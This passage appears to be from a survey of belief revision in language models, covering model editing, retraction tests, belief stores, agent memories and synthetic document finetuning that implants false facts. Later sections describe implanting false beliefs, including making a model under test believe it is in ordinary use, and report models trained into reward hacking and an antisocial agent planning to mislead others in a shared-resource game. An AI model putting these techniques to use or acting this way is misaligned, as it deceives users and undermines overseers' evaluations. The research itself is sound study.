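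All these models are far smaller than the ones people use, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better on their test. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) use ordinary pretrained models with an invented world set in the future in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. They built 41 sets of linked events between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon that causes floods, and checked them by hand for consistency. Because the events are new, they conflict less with what a model already knows than changes to existing facts do. If the United Kingdom were moved to Oceania, for example, there would be no sensible answer about which countries might win the next European football championship.

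Training an 8-billion-parameter model on false edits to well-known facts left it with 17.9% accuracy on related questions. Zheng and colleagues raised accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods by training models on generated news articles about future events and questions about those events. But their test mostly adds facts, so models have few old beliefs to give up. It also doesn't compare the model's probabilities with those of a Bayesian reasoner.

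### What a truth maintenance system could have supplied

Hase and colleagues' published paper lists thirteen open problems with model editing, one more than the preprint. Some of them don't arise in the invented world, because the Bayesian model has information about it that nobody has about the real world. Recorded justifications would have helped with others.

One problem is that the right response to evidence depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which someone who wants to know whether all ravens are black comes across a green apple. If the apple was the last object they hadn't seen, and every raven so far was black, they now know that all ravens are black. If there are billions of unseen objects, they learn almost nothing from the apple. In Ana's case, a reasoner who started with ten imaginary observations of each school rather than one would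 put the nursing school at 60% instead of 75% after reading the same ten sentences.

A truth maintenance system can record that a conclusion depends on a background belief, and withdraw the conclusion if that belief is withdrawn. It labels each belief only as in or out and can't represent how strongly to hold it, so it could have changed Ana from nurse to lawyer but not produced the 86%. It also can't choose the starting beliefs.

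The Bayesian model also needs initial assumptions, and if they are poor, exact updating can be unreliable. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that language models often did better on tasks using rough learned rules than using exact Bayesian updates, which indicates that their initial assumptions were wrong. This is less of a concern in the invented world, because Hase and colleagues gave the Bayesian model the dependencies between facts.

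An edit may also leave many possible worlds open. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. De Kleer's system could keep each possibility in its own environment, but it couldn't rank them unless somebody supplied the costs.

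Counting provides a way to rank the possibilities in the invented world. But every edit in the test specifies a new answer, such as a particular university. No edit leaves the edited fact itself open, as "these two people are compatriots" or "Ana didn't attend the nursing school" would.

Hase and colleagues also warn against pursuing coherence without limit. An agent that worked out every consequence of each new fact would get nothing else done, so at some point it should stop checking and act. They knew of no editing study that had compared methods using the same amount of computing.

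Truth maintenance systems reduce the computation needed to keep beliefs consistent, but it can still grow exponentially in the worst case. The designer has to decide how much consistency is worth the computation, for example by setting a limit like Ngair and Provan's on which environments the system considers.

The last of these problems is that language models lack a learned update mechanism, since training gives them little practice in revising beliefs. The classical systems can help most with this problem because each has an explicit update procedure that works for any belief with recorded justifications.

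Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) tried to teach a procedure of this kind in *PropMEND*. Their method extends MEND by training its extra network so that the edited model correctly answers questions whose answers follow from the new fact. For example, after learning that a fictional man was born in the United States, the model should name the currency of his country of birth.

PropMEND was tested on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives accuracy on these follow-up questions, split by whether the real-world entities (such as countries) and relations (such as currency) had appeared in the extra network's training. "Enlarged PropMEND" has an extra network about 20 times larger, trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000.

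| Method (% correct) | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Enlarged PropMEND | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

When the entities and relations were familiar, the enlarged version answered almost every question correctly, so a change to the weights can update a fact's consequences along with the fact. The extra size and training made no difference when both the entities and the relations were new. The network had mostly learned how to update the kinds of facts it was trained on. The same model could often draw the conclusion when the fact was in the prompt, getting about half of even the hardest questions right.

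## Withdrawing a reason in the prompt or in an external store

A model can often draw conclusions from a fact in its prompt that it doesn't draw when the same fact is edited into its weights. A prompt can also state the reasons for a conclusion, and a later message can withdraw one of them. We can then test directly whether the conclusion survives, as it should, when another reason still supports it, just as "Anna lives in Paris" did when Anna lost her job but kept her lease.

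### A test in two stages

Park, Lim and Choi ran such a test in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, using ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion weights. Each model first receives some evidence and answers a question about it. A new message then withdraws part of the evidence and repeats the question. This is a retraction rather than a revision because the message doesn't say that the withdrawn statement is false. The original evidence and the model's first answer stay in the conversation.

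The simplest task has three candidates with different scores. The rule is to choose the candidate who has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has it. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The second message withdraws "B has priority", so the scores decide, but the answer is still B. In the other version, B swaps scores with another candidate, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

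The parallel with Anna isn't exact, because her lease supported the belief all along, whereas B's score counts only when nobody has priority, like a justification with "someone has priority" in its outlist. A second task, from the ProofWriter logic puzzles, is closer to Anna's case. For example, Anne is quiet because she is blue and blue people are quiet, and also because she is kind and kind people are quiet. Withdrawing "Anne is blue" leaves the second argument intact.

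The other two tasks are FOLIO, in which models also work out what follows from a set of premises, and bAbI, in which they work out where someone is after a series of movements. The table gives the average scores of the ten models. For the last two columns, the models wrote a brief reason before giving their second answer.

| Task (% correct) | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
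|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, the models gave up a correct answer in more than half of the cases where they should have kept it. Written reasoning reduced this to a quarter.

The averages hide large differences between models. When the answer should have stayed the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8% of the time and OLMo-3-7B 0.2%. Five of the ten models did worse than random guessing, which would be right one time in three. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3-14B scored 17.1% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1%.

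The logic scores are harder to interpret. The models got many of the first answers wrong, but their second answers still counted. Whenever a logic answer should change, the correct new answer is "Unknown", so a model that responded to every withdrawal with "Unknown" would get all of those cases right. This may be why the models did better on FOLIO after a withdrawal that should change the answer (81.3%) than on the first question (63.1%). The 500 FOLIO test cases are also variations on only 24 original problems.

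### Losing a reason and losing the conclusion

The most common error on the priority task was to drop a conclusion because one reason for it had been withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi give an example, chosen because many models failed it, in which candidate S has priority and a score of 837. When S lost priority, two Gemma models chose X for having "the highest score at 774". They correctly turned to the scores but left S out of the comparison, as if S were no longer a candidate.

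The same mistake gives the right answer when another candidate has the highest score, so the 93.1% in the table is weak evidence that the models reassessed anything. OLMo-3-7B scored 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay, which is almost exactly what a model would score if it always dropped the candidate who lost priority.

Doyle's system checks a belief's other justifications before labelling it "out". Many of these models seem to skip that check. In a ProofWriter example, some also treated "out" as "false". They wrote that a statement could no longer be derived, then answered "False" instead of "Unknown".

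Some models make the opposite error. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) removed or added single premises in logic problems and found that small Qwen models often kept their old answers. When Qwen3-1.7B's first answer was right and the edit should have changed it, the model kept that answer 60% of the time. It got every case wrong where the edit removed the support for a conclusion. This test had only 30 cases, but the larger study had a similar result. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-4B was right in 49.0% of the cases where the answer should stay the same and 15.4% of those where it should change. So the same model can drop conclusions too readily on one task and hold on to them too long on another.

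Weight edits mostly fail in the second way. In Hase and colleagues' invented world, the model nearly always kept its old downstream answers after the edit. The difference probably arises because a weight edit trains the model on one fact without mentioning its consequences, while the conversation contains both the withdrawal and the old conclusion. The comparison is loose, since those edits replaced a fact and these messages only withdraw one. For the same reason, we can't infer from in-context editing's good scores on RippleEdits whether a model will keep a conclusion that has other support.

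### Instructions and further training

Telling the models how to handle a withdrawal made little difference. Park, Lim and Choi added instructions such as "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred" for five of the models. When the answer should stay the same, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks, and general advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points. On the priority task alone, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement there may have come from simply asking for care.

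Finetuning worked much better on the task used for training. After training on 1,000 examples of the priority task, Qwen3-14B's score on cases where the answer should stay the same rose from 17.1% to 99.8%. Across the four tasks, training on a task raised this score on that task by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points.

Little of this carried over to other tasks. Models trained on the priority task improved by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter when the answer should stay, but Llama-3.1-8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. Park, Lim and Choi leave open whether training taught a general ability to reassess evidence or just patterns specific to each task, though the weak transfer favours the second explanation. PropMEND's training also transferred poorly to new kinds of facts.

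### Repairing conflicts with a solver

Another approach is to store the model's answers outside it and have a separate program revise them. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They gave the system 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". They selected most of these by hand from a public database of common-sense facts.

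A solver then chooses which answers to reverse by looking for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Reversing an answer adds a penalty that depends on the model's confidence, and violating a constraint adds a penalty equal to its weight. For example, the model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which can't both be true. Reversing "plant" would also conflict with the answer that a pine is a tree, so the solver reverses "vertebrate". The penalties determine which beliefs to give up, as the entrenchment ranking does in the AGM account.

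The solver raised the system's F1 score, which penalises both accepting false statements and rejecting true ones, from 69.3 to 85.8. The score reached 86.6 when the system also showed the model relevant stored answers before asking a new question. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the other labels from the same constraints.

The solver can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak constraints linking these features to cats together outweighed the strong constraint that a rat is not a feline, so the solver concluded that a rat is a cat. De Kleer's system avoids this failure because it doesn't add up weak reasons, but it also can't choose between conflicting beliefs.

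BeliefBank follows the coherence theory, because it evaluates beliefs by how well they fit together. *MemShift* (2026) points out that BeliefBank's constraints relate beliefs to one another, not to their sources. The solver can therefore find beliefs that conflict, but not beliefs that came from a discredited source.

Hand-selected constraints also cover only a narrow range of questions. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model generate its own. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, their system prompts the model for statements that would imply it. For instance, "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal" imply "giraffes give live birth". The system checks whether the model accepts each statement and the inference connecting them, then repeats the process for each supporting statement. A solver resolves the conflicts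 in the resulting network, which averages more than 350 nodes.

On three sets of questions, the share of rules that the system's beliefs obeyed rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Some rise was expected, since the solver works by reducing violations of these same rules. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. BeliefBank, by contrast, had become more accurate as well as more consistent, which suggests that the quality of the constraints matters, though the two systems used different models and questions.

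Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of the later system's wrong answers. About 30% involved a missing rule, about 30% a false belief that the solver failed to correct, and about 10% a bad rule. In one case, the model hadn't produced the rule that one lung is enough, so the system answered that people can't survive losing a lung. In another, the model produced the argument that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement, so some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

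### Agent memories that record dependencies

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, often over many sessions. It usually keeps notes in an external memory, and these can go out of date, as beliefs can. *MEME* (2026) tested six memory systems on 100 simulated conversation histories. In one kind of question, the user says in advance how one fact will change if another does. For example, they say which medication they will switch to if their health condition changes, and later report that it has changed. The systems gave the updated answer only 3% of the time. In another kind, the change makes an old fact uncertain without supplying a replacement, and the systems recognised the uncertainty 2% of the time.

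Most of the systems had stored both the rule and the change, but either didn't retrieve the change or didn't use it. They ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model. Using Claude Opus 4.7 to manage one of the memories partly closed the gap, at about 23 times the cost. It helped because the stronger model worked out the consequence when it stored the change, so the new answer was already in the notes.

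Three recent systems from overlapping groups led by Yiqi Wang draw on truth maintenance and record dependencies explicitly. They differ in where the dependencies come from.

In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the links between notes as given in the test cases. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, PACMI marks the old address as superseded and any note it supported as needing verification. It keeps the old address for questions about the past, which is right when the world has changed and the original information was correct. On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, against 11 without the step that follows the links, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every test case had a single chain of three notes, so none tested whether a note should be kept because something else supported it.

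The second system, Tether, has a language model write the links. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, 2026) designed it for agents that check software and other products before publishing them. Suppose a library passes its check because a component passes, and the component passes because its signing key is valid. Weeks later, someone mentions that the key has been revoked. The message doesn't name the library, so the note that the library passed still looks valid.

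Tether works in two steps:

1. **Record the support.** When the agent stores the result of a check, the model also records which versions of other products the result depends on.
2. **Follow the links.** Before the agent reads a result, a program searches the whole memory for failures among the products it depends on, directly or through others. If it finds one, it changes "passed" to "not established", and the agent can run the check again.

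"Not established" in Tether corresponds to "out" in Doyle's terms, since it doesn't mean that the product would fail. But Tether never has to search for surviving support, because a product passes only if everything it depends on passes. In Doyle's terms, each result has a single justification, and losing any part of it makes the result "out".

In tests on simulated histories with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, an agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the products that should have failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every old result after any failure was just as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. The agent still published 25% of the failing products when the ordinary memory was shown in full, both when the model wrote notes and when the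 agent read them.

StateGraph, the third system, comes closest to testing for surviving support. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has noted that a user is free on Friday afternoon and that a 3 p.m. meeting is therefore possible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. StateGraph uses clues such as a shared task or the word "because" to find notes that might depend on each other. For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second note would still hold if the first became invalid and everything else stayed the same. When a note later becomes invalid, StateGraph withdraws a dependent note only if the dependence is strict and no independent support remains.

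On 50 test cases written by the researchers, StateGraph identified the notes to withdraw with an F1 score of 79.5, compared with 64.3 for the best existing memory system and 59.5 for a model given the full history. Removing the check for other support lowered the score to 68.2 and raised the rate of wrongful withdrawals from 5.2% to 21.0%. This is direct evidence that the check matters, but the test was small. The researchers ran no significance tests and no longer had a record of how many times they ran each version.

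### When the recorded links are wrong

Missing and false links do different kinds of harm. When Wang and colleagues deleted 5%, 10% and 20% of Tether's links at random, the share of failing products that the agent published because of an upstream failure rose to 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2%. Adding false links mainly led to unnecessary checks. This difference depends on having a reliable check to run. An assistant that wrongly discards a user's plans because of a false link can't always recover them as easily.

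Links are also much easier to record when the reason and the conclusion appear together. Tether's model captured 99.8% of them when the user described the dependencies in the same session as the check. When the user described them in an earlier session, the model captured 84.0% and the agent then published 9.4% of the failing products. When the description came in a later session, the model captured 65.8% and the agent published 22.1%. A problem solver in Doyle's system has an easier task, because it records each justification as it draws the inference.

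StateGraph has to reconstruct dependencies from conversations and finds fewer of them. Its search found 62.5% of the true links as candidates. The same language model then classifies the links, verifies them and looks for other support, so a mistake at one stage may recur at the next. The verification question also resembles the one that many models got wrong on the priority task, though StateGraph asks it about one pair of notes at a time. *TRACE* (2026) similarly has a model propose and then verify dependencies, and acknowledges that this may miss some.

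A program could avoid such judgements by logging which notes the model had read before writing each new one. According to *MemShift*, such a log only approximates the dependencies between notes. A model can read a note without relying on it, so if that note is withdrawn, also removing every note the model wrote after reading it would discard conclusions that still have good support.

All these tests also assume that the withdrawal or the new fact is genuine. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) tests a store that can accept or reject a user's correction. It accepts one if confidence in the old belief is below 0.75 or if a small collection of documents supports the correction, and it logs every decision. With a model of half a billion weights, it accepted 44% of true corrections to stored beliefs and 15% of false ones. The store also records whether each belief came from the model,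 a document, an inference or the user, but these labels don't identify which other beliefs would have to change once it accepts a correction.

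## Implanting false facts by training on synthetic documents

A targeted weight edit changes one statement, but often fails to change what follows from it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains the model on thousands of documents that treat the new claim as true and mention it in many settings. Researchers have mostly tested SDF with false claims, because a model is unlikely to have learned those elsewhere.

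### How the method works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. One of the facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). The procedure has four steps:

1. **Describe a world in which the claim is true.** The description runs to several paragraphs and includes background, supporting evidence and likely consequences.
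2. **Generate varied documents from the description.** A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and thinks of specific documents of each type. It then writes them and revises them. Each fact gets 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens.
3. **Mix in ordinary web text.** The researchers add an equal number of web pages. They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model learns to connect the claim with the marker and doesn't bring it up everywhere.
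4. **Finetune the model.** The model learns to predict the text of the documents, as it did in pre-training. The researchers used LoRA, as Hase and colleagues did, but with a correction of rank 64 instead of rank one.

Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

Suppose we used this method to make a model believe that Ana now works at the clinic in Braga. We would have to specify in the description whether she has moved house or commutes, and a generated staff newsletter might name her new manager. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Either the Earth's year has a different length in that world or something else keeps it the same, and we can specify which in the description before training begins.

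Whoever writes the synthetic documents therefore works out some of an implanted claim's consequences for the model. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The description of this claim also said that trading firms already built the effect into their algorithms. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, it included the effect in its plan and cited the invented research from the description. The model had to identify the claim as relevant, but it didn't have to infer that a trading firm could use it.

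The variety of the documents also matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its answers to questions about the claim's consequences. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim into what it already knows. But varied documents also spell out more of the consequences, so this comparison can't show how much the model inferred. To test that, researchers would need to ask about consequences that none of the documents mention.

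The synthetic documents were all in English, but the model asserted the false claims as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. Targeted weight edits made in one language had often failed to carry over to another.

### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training. They measure it by *generality* (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), *robustness* (whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument) and *internal representations* (whether the network represents the claim as it represents true statements). They sorted the 24 facts into four grades of plausibility:

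| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
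| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to write these into the model's weights.

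The generality tests never mention the implanted claim. For the false claim about baking temperature, one task is to write code for a smart oven, and another is a question about safety rules in commercial kitchens. Slocum and colleagues also ask for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one.

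Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, though less well on egregious facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting only part of a claim. It needs short sentences with a clear subject and object, but a sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't specify which amendment. Adding the missing context made the edit less precise. Generating many more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help either.

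A model can also mention a claim without letting it affect the answer. In one published example, models estimated how much tuition revenue certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance bring in. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand and estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't use the claim and estimated $23.4 million. The SDF model estimated $66 million. This is only one question, but it suggests that a judge who looks for signs of the claim in a response may overestimate how far the claim has spread.

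### Where the belief holds and where it breaks

Claims implanted by SDF withstand challenges better than claims given in a prompt. In 2022 Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that it had passed, then told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In the published transcripts, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model gave the true result. Across all the facts, this instruction lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. The SDF models also mostly kept their claims through a four-turn debate with another language model that pointed out contradictions.

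Extra reasoning had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and allowed it up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

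Egregious facts were much more fragile. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as the error. Each node in Doyle's system is either in or out at a given time, whereas this model used the claim in one setting and rejected it in another. Nobody had specified which settings should determine whether the model believed the claim.

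Gravity shows why such a claim is hard to implant. The length of a planet's year grows with the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun, but under an inverse-cube law it would grow with the square, at least for circular orbits. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so its year would last 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9. The model has probably seen the true figure many times, along with thousands of others that conflict with the false law, and no set of documents could replace them all. More generally, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted how well SDF would implant it, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

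Implanting even a more plausible claim can leave a model with contradictory beliefs. Slocum and colleagues confronted models with facts that conflicted with each implanted claim. The SDF models generally kept both the claim and the conflicting facts, and tried to explain the conflict away, often with vague remarks about needing a nuanced understanding, whereas a truth maintenance system would at least have recorded the contradiction.

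This makes robustness an awkward measure of success. It is useful to a developer who wants the implanted claim to last, but a good reasoner would give up a false belief when shown strong evidence against it. The SDF models did respond to one kind of evidence, as their belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But an account of the false claim swayed the original model about as strongly, so the models seem to defer to whatever a search returns without weighing it against what they know.

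### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They trained the first probes on general knowledge. For most facts, after either prompting or SDF, these probes classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Prompted models readily gave up the same claims when challenged, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief is firm.

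A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 topics they had left alone. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested each probe on the remaining one. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but with SDF they missed all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier.

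The probes may pick out a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied on features connected with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been responding to that difference.

### Side effects

Training on so many documents about one subject can make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. After Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, the model mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. The web text and the marker reduced such mentions but didn't eliminate them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces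 inside a model that simple tools can detect.

The damage can also extend to things the documents never mention. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on one false fact each. They then asked the copies whether real and invented things, such as the invented "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The average probability the copies assigned to an invented thing being real rose from 0.8% to 34.3%. Confidence in real things didn't fall, so a test of true facts alone would have missed the change.

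### Documents that are marked as false

A model can also learn a claim from documents that carry a warning against it. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. The original model could easily recognise these documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned the claims when trained on them.

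*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) cites *Negation Neglect* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) for the general finding that models can adopt claims that their training documents mark as false. Partly for this reason, Kumar and colleagues wrote their own training documents as plain assertions.

In Doyle's system, a designer could put "this document is unreliable" in the outlist of every claim taken from the document, and the system would drop those claims as soon as it accepted the warning. Finetuning has no equivalent step. The model learns to predict the words of the claim whether or not a warning precedes them. This is consistent with Qin and colleagues' finding that a sentence and its negation can have very similar gradients. If this is right, training a model on documents that repeat a claim in order to deny it may be a poor way to make the model give it up.

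One variation did prevent the belief from forming. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. After they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

### Supplying the false fact in the prompt

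SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. This is inconvenient for safety researchers, who might want to convince a model under test that it is in ordinary use, and to try many versions of that story. In November 2026 Sutradhar and Roger reported an attempt to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a labelled slot in its system prompt.

In prompt-conditioned SDF, each training document follows a system prompt with a slot containing the document's false fact. The model learns to write the document but not the prompt. The training data also includes true facts and ordinary questions, some with the slot empty or holding an irrelevant fact. At test time, the researchers put a new false fact in the slot. They count the model as believing the fact only if it acts on the fact without citing the prompt, even in its written reasoning.

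On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before training. Training on documents about 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on documents about 10,000 facts raised it to 86%. At the learning rate the researchers chose, training didn't increase belief in a false fact when the slot was empty. The slot works somewhat like an assumption in de Kleer's system, because the belief holds only while the slot contains it. A fact implanted by ordinary SDF stays in the weights and can't be withdrawn this way.

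The beliefs were weaker under challenge. Sutradhar and Roger had a user tell the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact. The trained model still asserted it at the end of 47% of the conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source raised this to 55%. Models trained on a single fact were more likely to keep asserting it.

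The reinforcement learning makes the results harder to interpret, since it may only have taught the model to hide its source. So Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the model's middle layers pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" as it answered. False facts in the slot brought up such words often in the original model but hardly ever in the trained models. However, before the reinforcement learning, this measure did not predict which facts the model would give up when challenged (correlation 0.03).

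The method may also suit small models better than large ones. After training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without citing the prompt. Most of the time it was following the prompt, which ordinary prompting already achieves.

### From a belief about users to conduct

A belief should also affect what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training a model on documents about its tendency to cheat on tasks can make it more or less likely to cheat, even if the documents contain no examples of cheating. Other researchers use SDF to change how a model generalizes from later training.

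In an October 2026 study, Kumar and colleagues examined in much more detail how one belief affects a model's behavior. They wrote four sets of documents about why people use AI assistants and trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each. All four sets used the same 1,625 everyday situations, such as a researcher using an assistant to survey a field. In the prosocial set, users mostly want to help others. In the antisocial set, they mostly want to exploit others. For example, the researcher leaves out contrary evidence to mislead funders. In the third set, users pursue legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth, they just want to finish the task.

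Each copy came to endorse its own account of users. The researchers then had the copies play a trust game, in which the model starts with $10 and can pass any part of it to a second player. That player receives three times what the model gave up and chooses how much to return. The table shows the average amount sent after the model saw a record of the other player's last ten exchanges. In the rows for a random device, the device decided how much came back.

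| Who decides the return, and their record | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|
| A person, generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants, generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device, generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person, exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A random device, exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model was cautious toward people, especially the group its documents described. But it sent most of its money to a device with a bad record, so it wasn't simply less willing to take risks. We would expect this if the documents had changed a belief about people's intentions.

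Other results fit that explanation less well. When asked how much they expected back from an AI user with a generous record, both the antisocial and prosocial models answered roughly $15, although the antisocial model sent less than half as much as the prosocial model. When the other player had no record, both models sent more than the original model.

The antisocial model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. When a request could serve good or bad purposes, seeing the same user's earlier requests barely changed its judgment but considerably changed the other models' judgments. Despite this suspicion, it helped with harmful requests more than the original model did, scoring 0.27 for assistance compared with 0.03.

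The largest change came in a fishing simulation. Five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to the original 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock lasts indefinitely. When all five agents ran the original model, the fish lasted the full twelve months in all five runs. When an antisocial agent replaced one of them, none of the 15 groups reached twelve months, and the fish lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and its private notes included plans to mislead the others in every run. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of the 15 groups lasted all twelve months.

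A belief that other people are exploitative could justify taking fish before they do, but it doesn't so easily explain lying to agents that keep to a fair share. The documents described exploitative users, and the model began to act like one. The training may therefore have changed the model's dispositions as well as its belief, and these experiments can't fully separate the two effects.

Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. A new set of antisocial texts that avoided describing how assistants behave still led to distrust and to the collapse of every mixed fishing group. When the model was trained on texts about misbehaving AI instead, it endorsed the antisocial account of users only 7.8% of the time, and 5 of 15 mixed groups survived. Texts about misfortunes that were nobody's fault didn't produce the suspicion either. The researchers also partly reversed the shift in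 the model's assistant character by limiting its internal activity along one direction, but the differences in belief and trust largely remained.

Some of the harm to cooperation may come from the training itself. Groups of only prosocial agents lasted twelve months in just 6 of 15 runs, a lower rate than groups running the original model. The trained models sometimes wrote document-like text or broke the simulation's format, and extra training reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. In that model, however, the antisocial copy predicted that strangers would return slightly more money than the prosocial copy did, and groups running the original version exhausted the fish about half the time.

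A small share of antisocial text was enough to produce the effect on belief. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training tokens and the rest was web text, the model endorsed the antisocial account 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

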